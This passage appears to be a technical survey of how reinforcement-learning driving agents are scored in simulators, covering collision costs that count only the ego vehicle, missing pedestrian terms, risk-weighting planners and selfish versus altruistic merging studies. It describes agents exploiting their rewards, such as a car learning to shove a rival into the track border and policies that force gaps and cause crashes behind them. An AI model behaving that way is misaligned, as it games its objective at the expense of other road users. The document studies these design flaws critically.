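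IDM cars can also brake harder than real ones. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, its target speed, when the ego vehicle cuts in 12 m ahead at 10 m/s. Its desired gap is 1 + 22.5 + 26.5 = 50 m, so the formula gives a braking rate of (50/12)², or about 17 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. The parameter *b* affects the desired gap but does not limit braking. Unless the simulator adds a limit, the car behind can avoid crashes that the same cut-ins would cause on a real road.

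The rules also limit the mistakes other drivers can make. In Distelzweig and colleagues' simulations, IDM cars follow the centre of their lane and adjust only their speed. If the ego vehicle blocks the lane, they wait behind it and never pull out into another car's path. Li and colleagues combined IDM with rules for changing lanes, so their simulated cars can crash in more ways.

A test by Jaeger and colleagues shows how much IDM traffic differs from the human drivers it replaces. They had a controller steer the ego vehicle along the path a human had driven in the recording. The controller's collision score in nuPlan, where 100 is best, was 98.8 when the other cars also followed the recording and 85.6 when IDM moved them.

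### Crashes after the drive is over

Even if the traffic can produce an induced crash, the simulation may stop too soon to show it. In the three-car example, C hits B 3.1 s after the cut-in, when the ego vehicle has travelled 62 m. If the drive ends because the ego vehicle reaches its destination within those 62 m, the crash never happens. nuPlan avoids this by running every scene for 15 s, whether or not the ego vehicle has finished. Jaeger and colleagues had to add a small bonus for every moment without a serious fault, because their agent could otherwise gain no more reward after completing its route.

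| Setup | How the other cars move | When the run ends | A crash between two other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, generated roads | By rules, including lane changes | The agent arrives, crashes, leaves the road or runs out of time | Possible, but costs the agent nothing |
| Jaeger and colleagues, training in nuPlan | As recorded in half the runs, by IDM in the rest | The agent commits a serious fault, or after 15 s | The agent cannot induce one in recorded traffic and is unlikely to in IDM traffic |
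| Cornelisse and colleagues | By the same policy as the agent | After about 9 s | Possible; the two cars that collide pay for it |
| *Beyond Policy Support*, training | As recorded | No simulation; training uses 3.2 s stretches of recordings | The agent cannot induce one |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, testing | In one of eight ways, seven of them reactive | The ego vehicle arrives, collides or leaves the road | Possible in reactive traffic, but not part of the results |

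Some simulators also remove cars from the road during a run. Li and colleagues recycle background cars that are far from the ego vehicle, so trouble that develops well behind it can disappear from the simulation. Cornelisse and colleagues remove each car when it reaches its goal. In the tests of Distelzweig and colleagues, cars disappear when they collide, which removes wrecks that might have blocked the road or caused a second crash. Removing collided cars also weakens the indirect protection that an ego-only cost can give. In the three-car example, B could be pushed forward and hit the ego vehicle about 1.3 s after the first impact, but this second collision cannot happen if B disappears at the first.

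The simulator removes cars when they collide, so it already detects crashes between any two of them. Reporting these crashes would take little extra work, but the total would include some unrelated to the ego vehicle.

### Who learns from a crash in self-play

Self-play seems to avoid this problem, because every car in the scene is learning and is penalized for its own crashes. If the ego vehicle cuts in and C hits B, then B and C each lose 0.75 points under the reward of Cornelisse and colleagues. The same policy drives all three cars, so one might expect it to learn to stop cutting in.

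Whether it does depends on which actions the penalty affects. In this kind of training, the policy π changes in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t^i \mid o_t^i)\, A_t^i\Big]$$

At time *t*, car *i* observes *o* and takes action *a*. The advantage, *A*, measures how much better the car's later rewards were than expected. Training makes the action more likely in similar situations if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative.

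Each car's advantage depends on that car's own rewards. The crash lowers the advantage for B, which braked hard, and for C, which followed too closely, so the policy learns to brake earlier when another car cuts in and to leave more room when following. The ego vehicle's advantage contains no penalty for the crash, and may be positive because the cut-in saved time. A single policy can learn both to cut in and to guard against cut-ins, because a driver looking for a gap observes a different situation from one following another car.

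Such a policy can make traffic worse overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that forcing a gap raises a car's chance of reaching its goal in time by 20 percentage points, adding 0.2 points to its average reward. Suppose it also makes two other cars crash in 20 percent of cases, lowering their combined reward by an average of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points. The three cars together lose 0.1 points on average, but the policy learns to force the gap because the car that does so gains 0.2. A penalty shared by all the cars would weaken that incentive.

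As training goes on, the followers may become so careful that crashes almost stop. This improves safety but also makes forcing a gap look harmless. A low crash rate in self-play can therefore come from considerate merging or from followers compensating for inconsiderate merging, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Cornelisse and colleagues found signs of pressure on cars to force their way into gaps. Cars with distant goals and little time tried to squeeze past others, and collided more often than cars with closer goals. The analysis was not limited to collisions between bystanders, so it does not show how often one car's hurry made two others crash.

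### Testing agents among unfamiliar drivers

If an agent has learned to rely on careful followers, it should do worse among drivers who behave differently. Distelzweig and colleagues tested this with BehaviorBench, a benchmark they released in May 2026. It places an agent among eight kinds of traffic:

- cars driven by IDM
- cars driven by a self-play policy with a simple reward
- aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, all from a second self-play policy that takes the weights of its reward as an input
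- a mixture of those three styles
- SMART, a model trained to imitate recorded human driving
- log replay

The researchers chose the 1,000 interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings for features such as crossing paths, near-collisions and dense traffic. The table gives the full results for the self-play agent mentioned earlier, which had trained with the simple reward. It gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.5 for leaving the road. For a collision, it lost 0.5 plus a tenth of its speed in metres per second, or 1.5 points at 10 m/s.

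| Traffic around the agent | At-fault collisions | Goal reached | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same self-play policy | 0.5% | 96.9% | 59.5 |
| Aggressive | 0.9% | 96.2% | 58.4 |
| Mixture of styles | 3.1% | 86.8% | 51.5 |
| Normal | 3.4% | 88.8% | 54.1 |
| IDM | 4.0% | 80.2% | 46.7 |
| SMART | 4.6% | 81.5% | 48.5 |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 76.0% | 44.3 |
| Log replay | 21.2% | 63.7% | 38.8 |

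The agent had eight times as many at-fault collisions among IDM cars as among copies of itself. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to its training opponents, learning habits that worked with those drivers but not with others. It did almost as well among aggressive drivers as among its own copies, perhaps because their reward, like its own, put little weight on anything except avoiding collisions and reaching the goal. It did much worse among cautious drivers. The figure for log replay is harder to interpret because the recorded cars could not react to the agent, so some of those collisions would not have happened with real drivers.

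More training did not solve the problem. Over 100 billion training steps, the collision rate stayed close to zero among the agent's own copies, but it stayed about ten times higher among IDM cars and did not steadily improve. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane keeping widened the gap between the two rates. Distelzweig and colleagues consider GigaFlow, an earlier self-play system, an effective solution. It varied the reward weights during training so that the agent met many driving styles, but this took ten days and 1.6 billion km of simulated driving.

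PDM, a rule-based planner, depended less on the traffic around it. Whatever the traffic, it had at-fault collisions in at most 3.1 percent of the interactive scenes, but it reached its goal in at most about 35 percent of them. It cannot change lanes and tends to wait, so its low collision rate comes partly from avoiding the manoeuvres these scenes require.

These BehaviorBench results do not measure induced crashes, because all six measures describe the ego vehicle: at-fault collisions, leaving the road, reaching the goal, comfort, direction and position in the lane. If the ego vehicle cuts in, causes vehicles B and C to crash, and continues smoothly to its goal, the drive can still get a full score.

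Of the eight kinds of traffic, SMART may be the most useful for finding such crashes. In the interactive scenes, it scored 0.74 for realism, compared with 0.80 for recorded human driving, 0.67 for IDM and 0.64 for the simple self-play policy. SMART also predicts new movement only every half second, so its cars can react late, as people do.

However, cars in traffic models that imitate people also crash without provocation. Cornelisse and colleagues report that in two leading models from 2024, cars collided in 5 to 6 percent of scenes, far more often than in the human recordings. Suppose other cars crash with each other in 5 percent of runs with a careful ego driver and 6 percent with a pushy one. With separate random runs for each driver, a researcher would need about 8,000 runs per driver to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.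 Repeating the same scenes and changing only the ego driver could require far fewer runs, provided that the traffic model's random choices also stay the same.

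## When is harm to pedestrians left out?

A cost can omit harm to a pedestrian for four reasons. The simulator or its cost function may leave people out, the simulated people may be unable to react to the ego vehicle, another car may hit them, or the cost may be no higher for hitting a person than for hitting a traffic cone. An ego-only cost always omits the harm when another car hits the pedestrian. The other three problems can hide harm even when the ego vehicle hits someone.

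### People missing from the cost function

Most driving simulators centre on vehicles. In *MetaUrban*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) note that some include pedestrians and cyclists, but all neglect pavements and plazas. Their simulator, designed for training delivery robots and electric wheelchairs, adds 1,100 animated human figures, along with cyclists, skateboarders and scooter riders.

The documentation pages for MetaUrban and MetaDrive both list a setting that assigns a cost of 1.0 to hitting a person, but the cost calculation code printed on each page doesn't use it. The code checks whether the vehicle has left the road, hit another vehicle or hit an object, and otherwise records zero. As printed, it therefore records a cost of 1.0 for hitting a cone but zero for hitting a person. On both pages, the description of the setting for people refers to "crashing to other vehicles", wording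 apparently copied from the line above.

The reward is calculated separately from the cost. In MetaUrban and in MetaDrive's recorded scenes, an agent loses 1 point of reward for hitting a person, the same as for hitting a vehicle or an object. An agent trained there with a constrained method would therefore receive a small reward penalty for hitting people, but those collisions would not count toward its cost budget.

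On MetaDrive's generated roads, the reward has no term for hitting a person either. This has little effect by default, because MetaDrive's *Environments* describes these roads as filled with vehicles and obstacles. It would matter if a team added pedestrians without editing the code. In the safety version of these roads, the drive continues after the agent hits a vehicle or an object, but hitting a person would still end it. The agent would then lose its remaining reward but also stop adding costs, so an agent over its cost budget could end up with a lower total cost by hitting someone.

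### Pedestrians who cannot react

Under log replay, pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. This leaves out reactions like the one described in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), where a pedestrian becomes more likely to cross when a car slows down near a crosswalk. Wongpiromsarn writes everyone else's movements as **E**(τ, ω), where τ is the car's path and ω covers unknowns such as how attentive the other people are, but in log replay **E** is the same for every τ.

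Replaying recorded pedestrians can make the cost too high or too low. If the ego vehicle fails to brake, a recorded pedestrian walks into it even where a real one might jump back, so the cost is too high. If the ego vehicle passes very close, the recorded pedestrian just walks on, and the cost leaves out the harm a real one might suffer by leaping into a cycle lane or running into the path of another car. Replay also discourages the agent from yielding, because a pedestrian who waited at the kerb in the recording keeps waiting even if the ego vehicle stops, so the agent only loses time.

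The same assumption can be built into the cost. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained agents in MetaDrive on scenes Waymo had recorded. To estimate the risk of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, they added random noise to that person's recorded path. The noise represents uncertainty about where the person will be, but not the possibility that the ego vehicle will startle them.

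### A pedestrian hit by another car

Suppose the ego vehicle stops to let a pedestrian cross and hides the pedestrian from the driver behind, who pulls out to overtake at 12 m/s. The pedestrian may emerge from in front of the ego vehicle only 1.7 m from the overtaking car's path, which takes 1.2 s to walk at 1.4 m/s. If the car is 14 m away when its driver first sees the pedestrian and it doesn't slow down, the car and the pedestrian reach the same spot at about the same time. A driver who reacts in 1 s and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 22 m to stop.

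The ego-only cost is zero because the collision is between two other road users. A rule that always blames the ego vehicle for contact with a pedestrian would not help, since there was no such contact. (The 2023 crash involving a Cruise robotaxi also involved two cars and a pedestrian, but there the human-driven car hit her first and the robotaxi hit her afterwards.)

The ego vehicle was right to stop, but stopping several metres further back would have blocked less of the other driver's view. An ego-only cost gives the agent no incentive to learn to stop there.

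### A person priced like a traffic cone

Suppose a team repairs MetaDrive's cost function by adding the missing check at the listed value of 1.0. Hitting a person then costs exactly as much as hitting a cone. The table compares three policies with invented crash rates, under a budget of 0.10 per drive:

| Policy | Cones hit per 100 drives | Pedestrians hit per 100 drives | Cost per drive if each strike costs 1 | Cost per drive if a pedestrian strike costs 100 |
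|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 |

All three policies have equal costs and meet the budget, so constrained training selects the one with the highest reward. If waiting for people takes longer than steering around cones, policy C could have the highest reward. The multiplier λ cannot distinguish between the policies because it applies only to the total cost.

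When a pedestrian strike has a cost of 100, only policy A meets the budget. However, an agent can still offset one pedestrian strike by avoiding 100 cone strikes. Separate budgets for people and objects, each with its own multiplier, would prevent that trade.

Li and Okhrin's reward function deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a vulnerable road user, meaning a pedestrian, cyclist or anyone else not protected by a vehicle body. It also deducts 15 points for leaving the road, the same penalty as for hitting a pedestrian.

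### Weighing the risk to each road user

A designer can estimate how badly each person would be hurt instead of setting a fixed penalty for each type of contact. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; journal version 2023) does this with a planner that does not use reinforcement learning. The planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each one poses to each road user, and follows the path with the lowest cost until it replans at the next time step.

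Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm *H*, a number between 0 and 1. For road user A in a collision with B, the harm depends on the impact speed, adjusted for the two masses *m*:

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_A - \mathbf{v}_B \rVert$$

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v_A - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Here **v** is a velocity, with both size and direction, and the vertical bars give one road user's speed relative to the other. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients *c* to US crash records, separately for protected and unprotected people, so that *H* follows the probability of a serious injury.

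If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian, Δ*v* is about 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.5 m/s for the car. If the car instead hits a stationary car of equal mass, Δ*v* is 5 m/s for each. A cost based only on harm to the ego vehicle's occupants would therefore be much lower for hitting the pedestrian than for hitting the other car.

The planner combines everyone's risks in a single cost:

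$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

*J_B* is the average risk across all road users, and *J_E* is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. *J_M* reflects the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. *J_R* gives less weight to people responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule. The weights *w* set how much each term matters. The planner also rejects any path above a maximum risk if a safer one is available, so it may stay behind cyclists instead of overtaking them.

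The equality term can make the planner prefer a path that raises one party's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose one path gives the ego vehicle a risk of 0.001 and a cyclist a risk of 0.019. With weights of 1, the first two terms add up to 0.010 + 0.018 = 0.028. A second path leaves the cyclist's risk the same but raises the ego vehicle's to 0.019. The sum falls to 0.019 + 0 = 0.019, so the planner would choose the second path. In this two-person case, setting *w_E* below half of *w_B* prevents the problem.

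Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenes, some recorded and some designed to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility because the other road users did not react to the car. They compared the planner with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put vulnerable road users at much lower risk than the selfish planner did, while the risk to the car was similar under both.

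In the simulated accidents, the total harm to people outside the car was similar for the ethical and selfish planners, although there were few accidents to compare. The result was clearer for predicted risk, which the ethical planner was designed to reduce.

### Putting those risks into a cost budget

Li and Okhrin used the same harm formula and the first three terms of the cost in constrained reinforcement learning. High-risk moments were so rare that the agent struggled to learn from them, so they replayed those moments more often during training. They trained on 1,300 recorded scenes and tested on 75 others. The table shows the average risks for their main agent at two cost limits, and for an agent trained without a risk cost:

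| Whose risk the cost included | Cost limit | Risk to the ego vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Ego vehicle's only | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Everyone's | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Ego vehicle's only | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Counting only the ego vehicle's risk removed most of the risk to others. Counting everyone's risk reduced it further, but this result depended on the training method. Li and Okhrin also tested two simpler versions of the agent at three cost limits. In five of the six comparisons, the agent trained on everyone's risk created more risk for others than the one trained only on ego risk. They attribute this to ineffective training. The two costs also measure different things, so the same limit may be stricter for one than for the other.

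Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that Geisslinger and colleagues estimated every risk from the automated car's point of view. A cyclist in a driver's blind spot can see the car, but the driver cannot see the cyclist, so they have different information about a possible collision. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say the earlier planner ignores differences in severity. This seems unfair, because its harm formula gives each party a separate value.

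Their own planner can minimise the ego vehicle's risk, everyone else's, or the average of the two. They compared these settings in 683 junction, merging and highway scenes. Minimising the average instead of only the ego vehicle's risk raised the ego vehicle's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. Minimising only other people's risk gave the worst overall result because the ego vehicle took on so much risk. These figures are again predicted risks, and they do not separate pedestrians or cyclists from other road users.

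*MC-Risk* (2026) instead maps the risk around the ego vehicle. It calculates risk around vulnerable road users separately from risk around motor vehicles, and severity depends on the type of road user and on speed.

Geisslinger and colleagues, Li and Okhrin, and Tolksdorf and colleagues all calculate risk only for collisions that involve the ego vehicle. Tolksdorf and colleagues state that they leave out collisions between other road users. These methods give more weight to pedestrians the ego vehicle might hit, but no weight to pedestrians who might be hit by another vehicle, such as an overtaking car.

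### Who should set the weights?

A common objection to severity weights is that engineers have no special authority to decide how much one person's safety matters compared with another's. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) notes that drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and policymakers may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to Geisslinger and colleagues in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf and colleagues report a criticism from the debate that some of the planner's principles were out of context and could conflict with each other. In the cyclist example, lowering average risk conflicts with making risk more equal.

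A severity weight depends on both facts and value judgements. Crash records can show how often an impact at 10 m/s seriously injures a pedestrian. Deciding how many damaged bumpers should count as much as one serious injury, or how much extra risk a passenger should accept to protect a cyclist, requires a value judgement. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left age and gender out of their injury estimates and excluded property damage altogether. They left the choice of weights to public agreement, which might differ between countries.

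Equal weights are a value judgement too. Assigning a cost of 1.0 to both a person and a cone treats them as equally important, and assigning zero to the person ranks the person below the cone. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from the Munich ethics institute that helped develop the planner, points out that even ordinary decisions about braking and distance determine who bears more risk. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, shares Koopman and Widen's concern about risk transfer, where vulnerable road users could face more danger even if there are fewer crashes overall. If a new policy had ten fewer bumper scrapes and five more pedestrian strikes, an unweighted count would show an improvement of five collisions.

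Hölzer recommends that cars brake rather than swerve by default when a crash seems imminent. This would reduce the need to choose between victims at the last moment, but it does not specify how much room a car should leave a pedestrian beforehand.

Wongpiromsarn's method replaces numerical weights with an order of priority. A designer could rank avoiding pedestrians above avoiding objects, so that sparing any number of traffic cones would not justify a higher risk to a person. Each rule has a threshold, and if two paths both keep the risk to pedestrians below that rule's threshold, the method uses lower-priority rules to choose between them. The designer still has to choose the order and the thresholds, but far more people would agree that pedestrians come before cones than would agree on numerical weights for each. The rules can also apply to everyone's movements, so a designer could write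 one that covers pedestrians hit by other cars.

Researchers can report how many times the vehicle hit each type of road user. Readers with different values could then apply their own weights, and a missing check for pedestrians would be easier to notice. MetaDrive's documentation already suggests recording what kind of object caused each cost.

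## Do agents that count only their own outcomes make driving more dangerous for others?

Some studies trained similar agents with selfish and considerate rewards and compared how the surrounding traffic fared. Others put different drivers into the same scene and measured how the outcome changed for everyone else. Both kinds of study found harm to other road users that did not appear in the ego vehicle's own collision record. However, none changed only the collision cost, so it is unclear how much of the harm comes from an ego-only cost.

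### An angle between self and others

Most of the training experiments use social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people weigh their own rewards against other people's. In driving research it is an angle, φ. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, write an agent's total reward as:

$$R_i = r_i \cos\phi_i + r_i^{-} \sin\phi_i$$

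Here *r_i* is the agent's own reward and *r_i*⁻ is the other agents' rewards combined into one number. At 0° the agent is purely selfish, because the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0. At 45° it weights both rewards equally, and at 90° it ignores its own.

Dividing the formula by cos φ gives *r_i* + *r_i*⁻ tan φ, which ranks actions in the same order as the original does for any angle below 90°. One point of other people's reward is therefore worth tan φ points of the agent's own. If a cut-in gains the agent 2 points and takes 3 points in total from the drivers behind, the agent cuts in when 2 is greater than 3 tan φ, which is true at any angle below about 34°. In the earlier choice between braking and swerving, braking has the lower expected cost at any angle above about 18°.

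An angle of 45° can favour the neighbours as a group. If *r_i*⁻ is a sum over 20 neighbouring cars, each neighbour counts as much as the agent, so together they count 20 times as much. Toghi and colleagues reduce this effect by giving less weight to human-driven cars that are further away.

The angle applies to everything in the rewards. If they cover speed, comfort and crashes, a larger angle makes the agent give more weight to other people's speed, comfort and crashes. An experiment that changes only the angle therefore cannot show which of the three caused the result.

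### Cars that do not make room

Toghi and colleagues simulated a highway with four automated cars and 20 human-driven ones, whose speed followed the Intelligent Driver Model, while another car tried to merge from a ramp. Each automated car could change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on, and was rewarded for how far, how fast and how smoothly it travelled. The altruistic cars also gained from their neighbours' rewards and received a large bonus when the merging car succeeded. The egoistic cars (φ = 0) gained nothing by helping.

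The researchers tested the trained cars in 2,000 new episodes. When the automated cars were egoistic and a human driver was merging, most merges failed. Even when the merging car was automated and took more risks, it failed more than a third of the time. The table compares two cases with a human driver merging:

| Altruistic cars among the four automated ones | Successful merges | Episodes with a crash | Average distance travelled |
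|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25.6% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 87.8% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

In most of the crashes, a car failed to merge and hit the barrier at the end of the ramp, because cars in this simulator cannot stop on the highway or the ramp. An ego-only cost would be zero for each of the automated cars, since none of them touched the merging car. Crash rates would probably be much lower on a real road, where a driver who finds no gap can brake and wait.

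The reward design also made the result of this comparison nearly certain in advance. Toghi and colleagues report that the bonus for a successful merge was about ten times as large as the other rewards. Only the cars that received a bonus for letting another vehicle in learned to do so.

Toghi and colleagues designed the scene so that no single car could open a gap alone, which makes it hard to say which car caused a crash. Changing only one egoistic car's driver would usually not have prevented the crash. Testing one driver change at a time would therefore identify none of the four cars as a cause, even though together they could have prevented it.

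Crashes and failed merges were lowest at an angle somewhere between the two extremes. With altruistic cars, both automated and human-driven cars also travelled further on average, even though one automated car often had to slow down and hold up the traffic behind it.

The same team (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with a different learning method in *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic*. They assumed every human driver was egoistic and tested automated cars with angles of 0° (egoistic) and 45° (altruistic) in 3,000 episodes. The merging car usually crashed after about 220 m or got stuck on the ramp when the automated cars were egoistic, but typically merged and travelled about 450 m when they were altruistic.

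### When the other drivers are aggressive

In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Mixed-autonomy Traffic*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) compared egoistic and altruistic cars that both had a safety filter to block actions likely to cause an imminent collision. This came closer to separating the effects of selfishness from those of carelessness. The altruistic cars still did better, so the difference probably did not come from egoistic cars neglecting their own safety.

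The advantage grew as the researchers made the human drivers more aggressive. Aggressive drivers followed half a second behind the car in front and ignored how their lane changes affected others, while conservative drivers kept a 3-second gap. Conservative drivers made room for the merging car themselves, so the automated cars had less to do.

Even for altruistic cars, the crash rate depended heavily on how the surrounding drivers behaved. Valiente and colleagues retrained the altruistic design from the second merging experiment and tested it with each kind of driver. It crashed in 14.8 percent of episodes among aggressive drivers, 9.4 percent among moderate ones and 1.1 percent among conservative ones. A selfish policy can therefore look almost harmless in a simulator where the other drivers are conservative.

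These merging experiments are several years old. They used small neural networks and simulated human drivers that followed formulas. One research group ran all of them and built both the scenes and the agents, and every scene required cooperation.

### A selfish car on the ramp

Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, trained the merging car instead of the cars already on the highway. The simulation ran in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Poots defined one utility for the ego vehicle and another for the cars directly ahead of and behind it in the lane it was joining:

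$$U_{\text{ego}} = w_1 v + w_2 \min(v_L - v,\, 0)$$

$$U_{\text{others}} = w_3 G - w_4 D + w_5 \min(v - v_T,\, 0)$$

Here *v* is the ego vehicle's speed, *v_L* the speed of the car ahead and *v_T* the speed of the car behind. *G* is the length of the gap between those two cars, and *D* is the ego vehicle's distance from the middle of that gap. The ego vehicle benefits from going fast, but not faster than the car ahead. The other vehicles benefit if the ego vehicle picks a long gap, enters near the middle and is at least as fast as the car behind.

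In the merging area the agent received *U*_ego cos φ + *U*_others sin φ, except that it received −20 if it crashed. This penalty was the same at every angle, so all the agents had the same ego-only collision penalty and differed only in how they weighed the other terms. Poots tested each angle over 100 merges:

| Outcome per 100 merges | Selfish (0°) | Equal weights (45°) | Altruistic (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|
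| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard braking by at least one driver | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Car behind less than 10 s from hitting the ego vehicle | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ego vehicle less than 10 s from hitting the car ahead | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Entry well off the middle of the gap | 19 | 6 | 36 |
| Average merging speed | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |

The times to collision assume that both cars keep their current speeds. The highway traffic had a target speed of about 26 m/s. On average, the selfish agent merged at 4.6 m/s below that speed, and the agent with equal weights merged at 1.9 m/s below it. The selfish agent's reward did not encourage it to match the speed of the car behind.

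One collision in 100 merges is too few to show a difference between the selfish agent and the others. The difference in hard braking, 9 against 2, is of borderline statistical significance. The difference in gap position, 19 against 6, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the considerate agent's reward specifically included gap position.

The altruistic agent, which ignores its own interests, did worst on that measure, with 36 poor positions. It left room for the car behind but often merged badly in relation to the car ahead. In four of its seven hard-braking cases, the ego vehicle itself braked hard.

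Poots's results suggest only that a penalty for the agent's own crashes can keep them rare while the agent still forces other cars to brake, and that adding the neighbours' interests to the reward can reduce this braking. Poots did not report whether the braking caused crashes further back.

### A rival pushed into the border

So far the selfish agents have harmed others only as a side effect, but in a small study of two cars on a track, one agent had a direct incentive to make the other crash. Abdelrahman (2023), in *Development and Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles in Both Fully Automated and Mixed Traffic Conditions*, trained a red and a blue car to reach a finish line as fast as possible. Each car gained 100 points for finishing and lost 10 for crashing, which also sent it back to the start.

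The red car learned to drive close to the blue car and push it towards the track border. When the blue car hit the border, it returned to the start, leaving the red car alone on the track. Without communication between the cars, 13 of 20 laps ended in a crash. Each car had driven ten laps alone without crashing, so a lack of basic driving skill did not cause the crashes.

The agent benefited from this behaviour because of the restart rule. On a real road, a wreck may block the way, leaving the driver behind it with nothing to gain. Still, the example shows that an agent with an ego-only cost can learn to cause another driver's crash, not just ignore it, if the crash clears its path.

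Abdelrahman then let the cars share their sensor readings and gave each car 100 points when its partner finished. After further training, there were no crashes in ten laps. The sensor sharing, the new reward and the extra training were introduced together, so the result does not show how much the reward contributed. Sharing in one direction alone had already cut the crashes to one in ten laps.

### The same scene with a different driver

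*VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured effects on other traffic more directly. Nine language models each controlled a car in SUMO, choosing target speeds, braking, lane changes and turns while handling requests from a simulated passenger. In 80 of the 112 test tasks, only the ego vehicle is driven by a language model. In the other 32, a fixed model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, also drives three other cars alongside ordinary SUMO traffic.

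The researchers ran each task twice with the same setup, first with SUMO's native driver controlling the ego vehicle and then with a language model. The difference between the two runs estimates the effect of changing the driver, and a crash that neither driver would have prevented cancels out.

Let *c* equal 1 if a surrounding vehicle was in at least one collision during a run, and 0 otherwise. *M* marks the run with the language model and *S* the run with SUMO's driver. The change in the collision rate, in percentage points, is:

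$$\Delta C = \frac{100}{N_{\text{trip}}} \sum_{t} \sum_{v} \left(c^{M}_{tv} - c^{S}_{tv}\right)$$

The sums cover every task *t* and every surrounding vehicle *v* that has a trip to complete, and *N*_trip is the total number of those trips. If there are 400 trips and the new driver causes two other cars to collide in one task, Δ*C* rises by 0.5 points. If the ego vehicle hits another car, Δ*C* rises by 0.25 points, because only the other car counts as a surrounding vehicle. The measure includes induced crashes but does not separate them from collisions with the ego vehicle.

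Yang and colleagues used a similar formula for trips that surrounding vehicles failed to complete in time. They also measured how much later these vehicles arrived and how much longer they queued. In the multi-agent tasks, every driver they evaluated lowered the arrival rate of the surrounding vehicles compared with SUMO's driver. The table shows four of the models:

| Driver | Ego collisions in 112 tasks | Average speed | Own arrivals, single-agent / multi-agent | Effect on surrounding vehicles |
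|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 11.4 km/h | 20.0% / 9.4% | Largest burden overall, mostly delays and missed trips |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4 | 19.0 km/h | 62.5% / 56.3% | Smallest burden overall |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 | 19.2 km/h | 65.0% / 65.6% | Smallest burden in multi-agent tasks, with a lower collision rate than the baseline |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 16.9 km/h | 36.3% / 40.6% | Smallest burden in single-agent tasks, largest in multi-agent tasks |

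OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol drove slowly and never hit anything. In the multi-agent tasks, it had the highest score for driving quality, 87.2 out of 100, which deducts points for the ego vehicle's own faults, such as near misses and unjustified stops. But by the researchers' overall measure, it imposed the largest burden on everyone else. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash imposed the smallest burden, but an ego-only collision cost would rank it below GPT-5.6-Sol because it had four collisions.

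This is good evidence that an ego collision count can miss harm to other traffic, but most of that harm was lost time. The ego count agreed more closely with surrounding vehicles' collisions. Qwen3.8-27B caused the largest increase in surrounding vehicles' collision rate in the multi-agent tasks, and over all tasks it had more ego collisions than any other model except two older vision-language models, which had 18 and 27. Some of that agreement is automatic, because hitting another car adds to both counts.

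### How far to trust the burden figures

The overall burden is the average of four measures that Yang and colleagues put on a common scale, so the ranking depends on how they set that scale. An increase of 1.25 percentage points in collisions counts as 100, as do 45 vehicle-seconds of later arrival per task or 60 vehicle-seconds of queueing. One percentage point of missed trips counts as 1, so a percentage point of collisions weighs 80 times as much. Ranking the drivers by collisions alone would give a different order. Yang and colleagues describe the overall burden as a visual summary, not a further evaluation metric.

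A short delay can be enough for a trip to count as missed. The time limit is normally 10 s after the last required arrival in the baseline run, or after the last scheduled event if that is later. If the last required arrival is at 40 s and no event follows, the limit is 50 s. A driver who delays that car by 11 s makes it miss its trip, although it may be only a few metres from its destination. A very slow ego vehicle is therefore likely to score badly on both missed trips and delays, because it holds up other cars.

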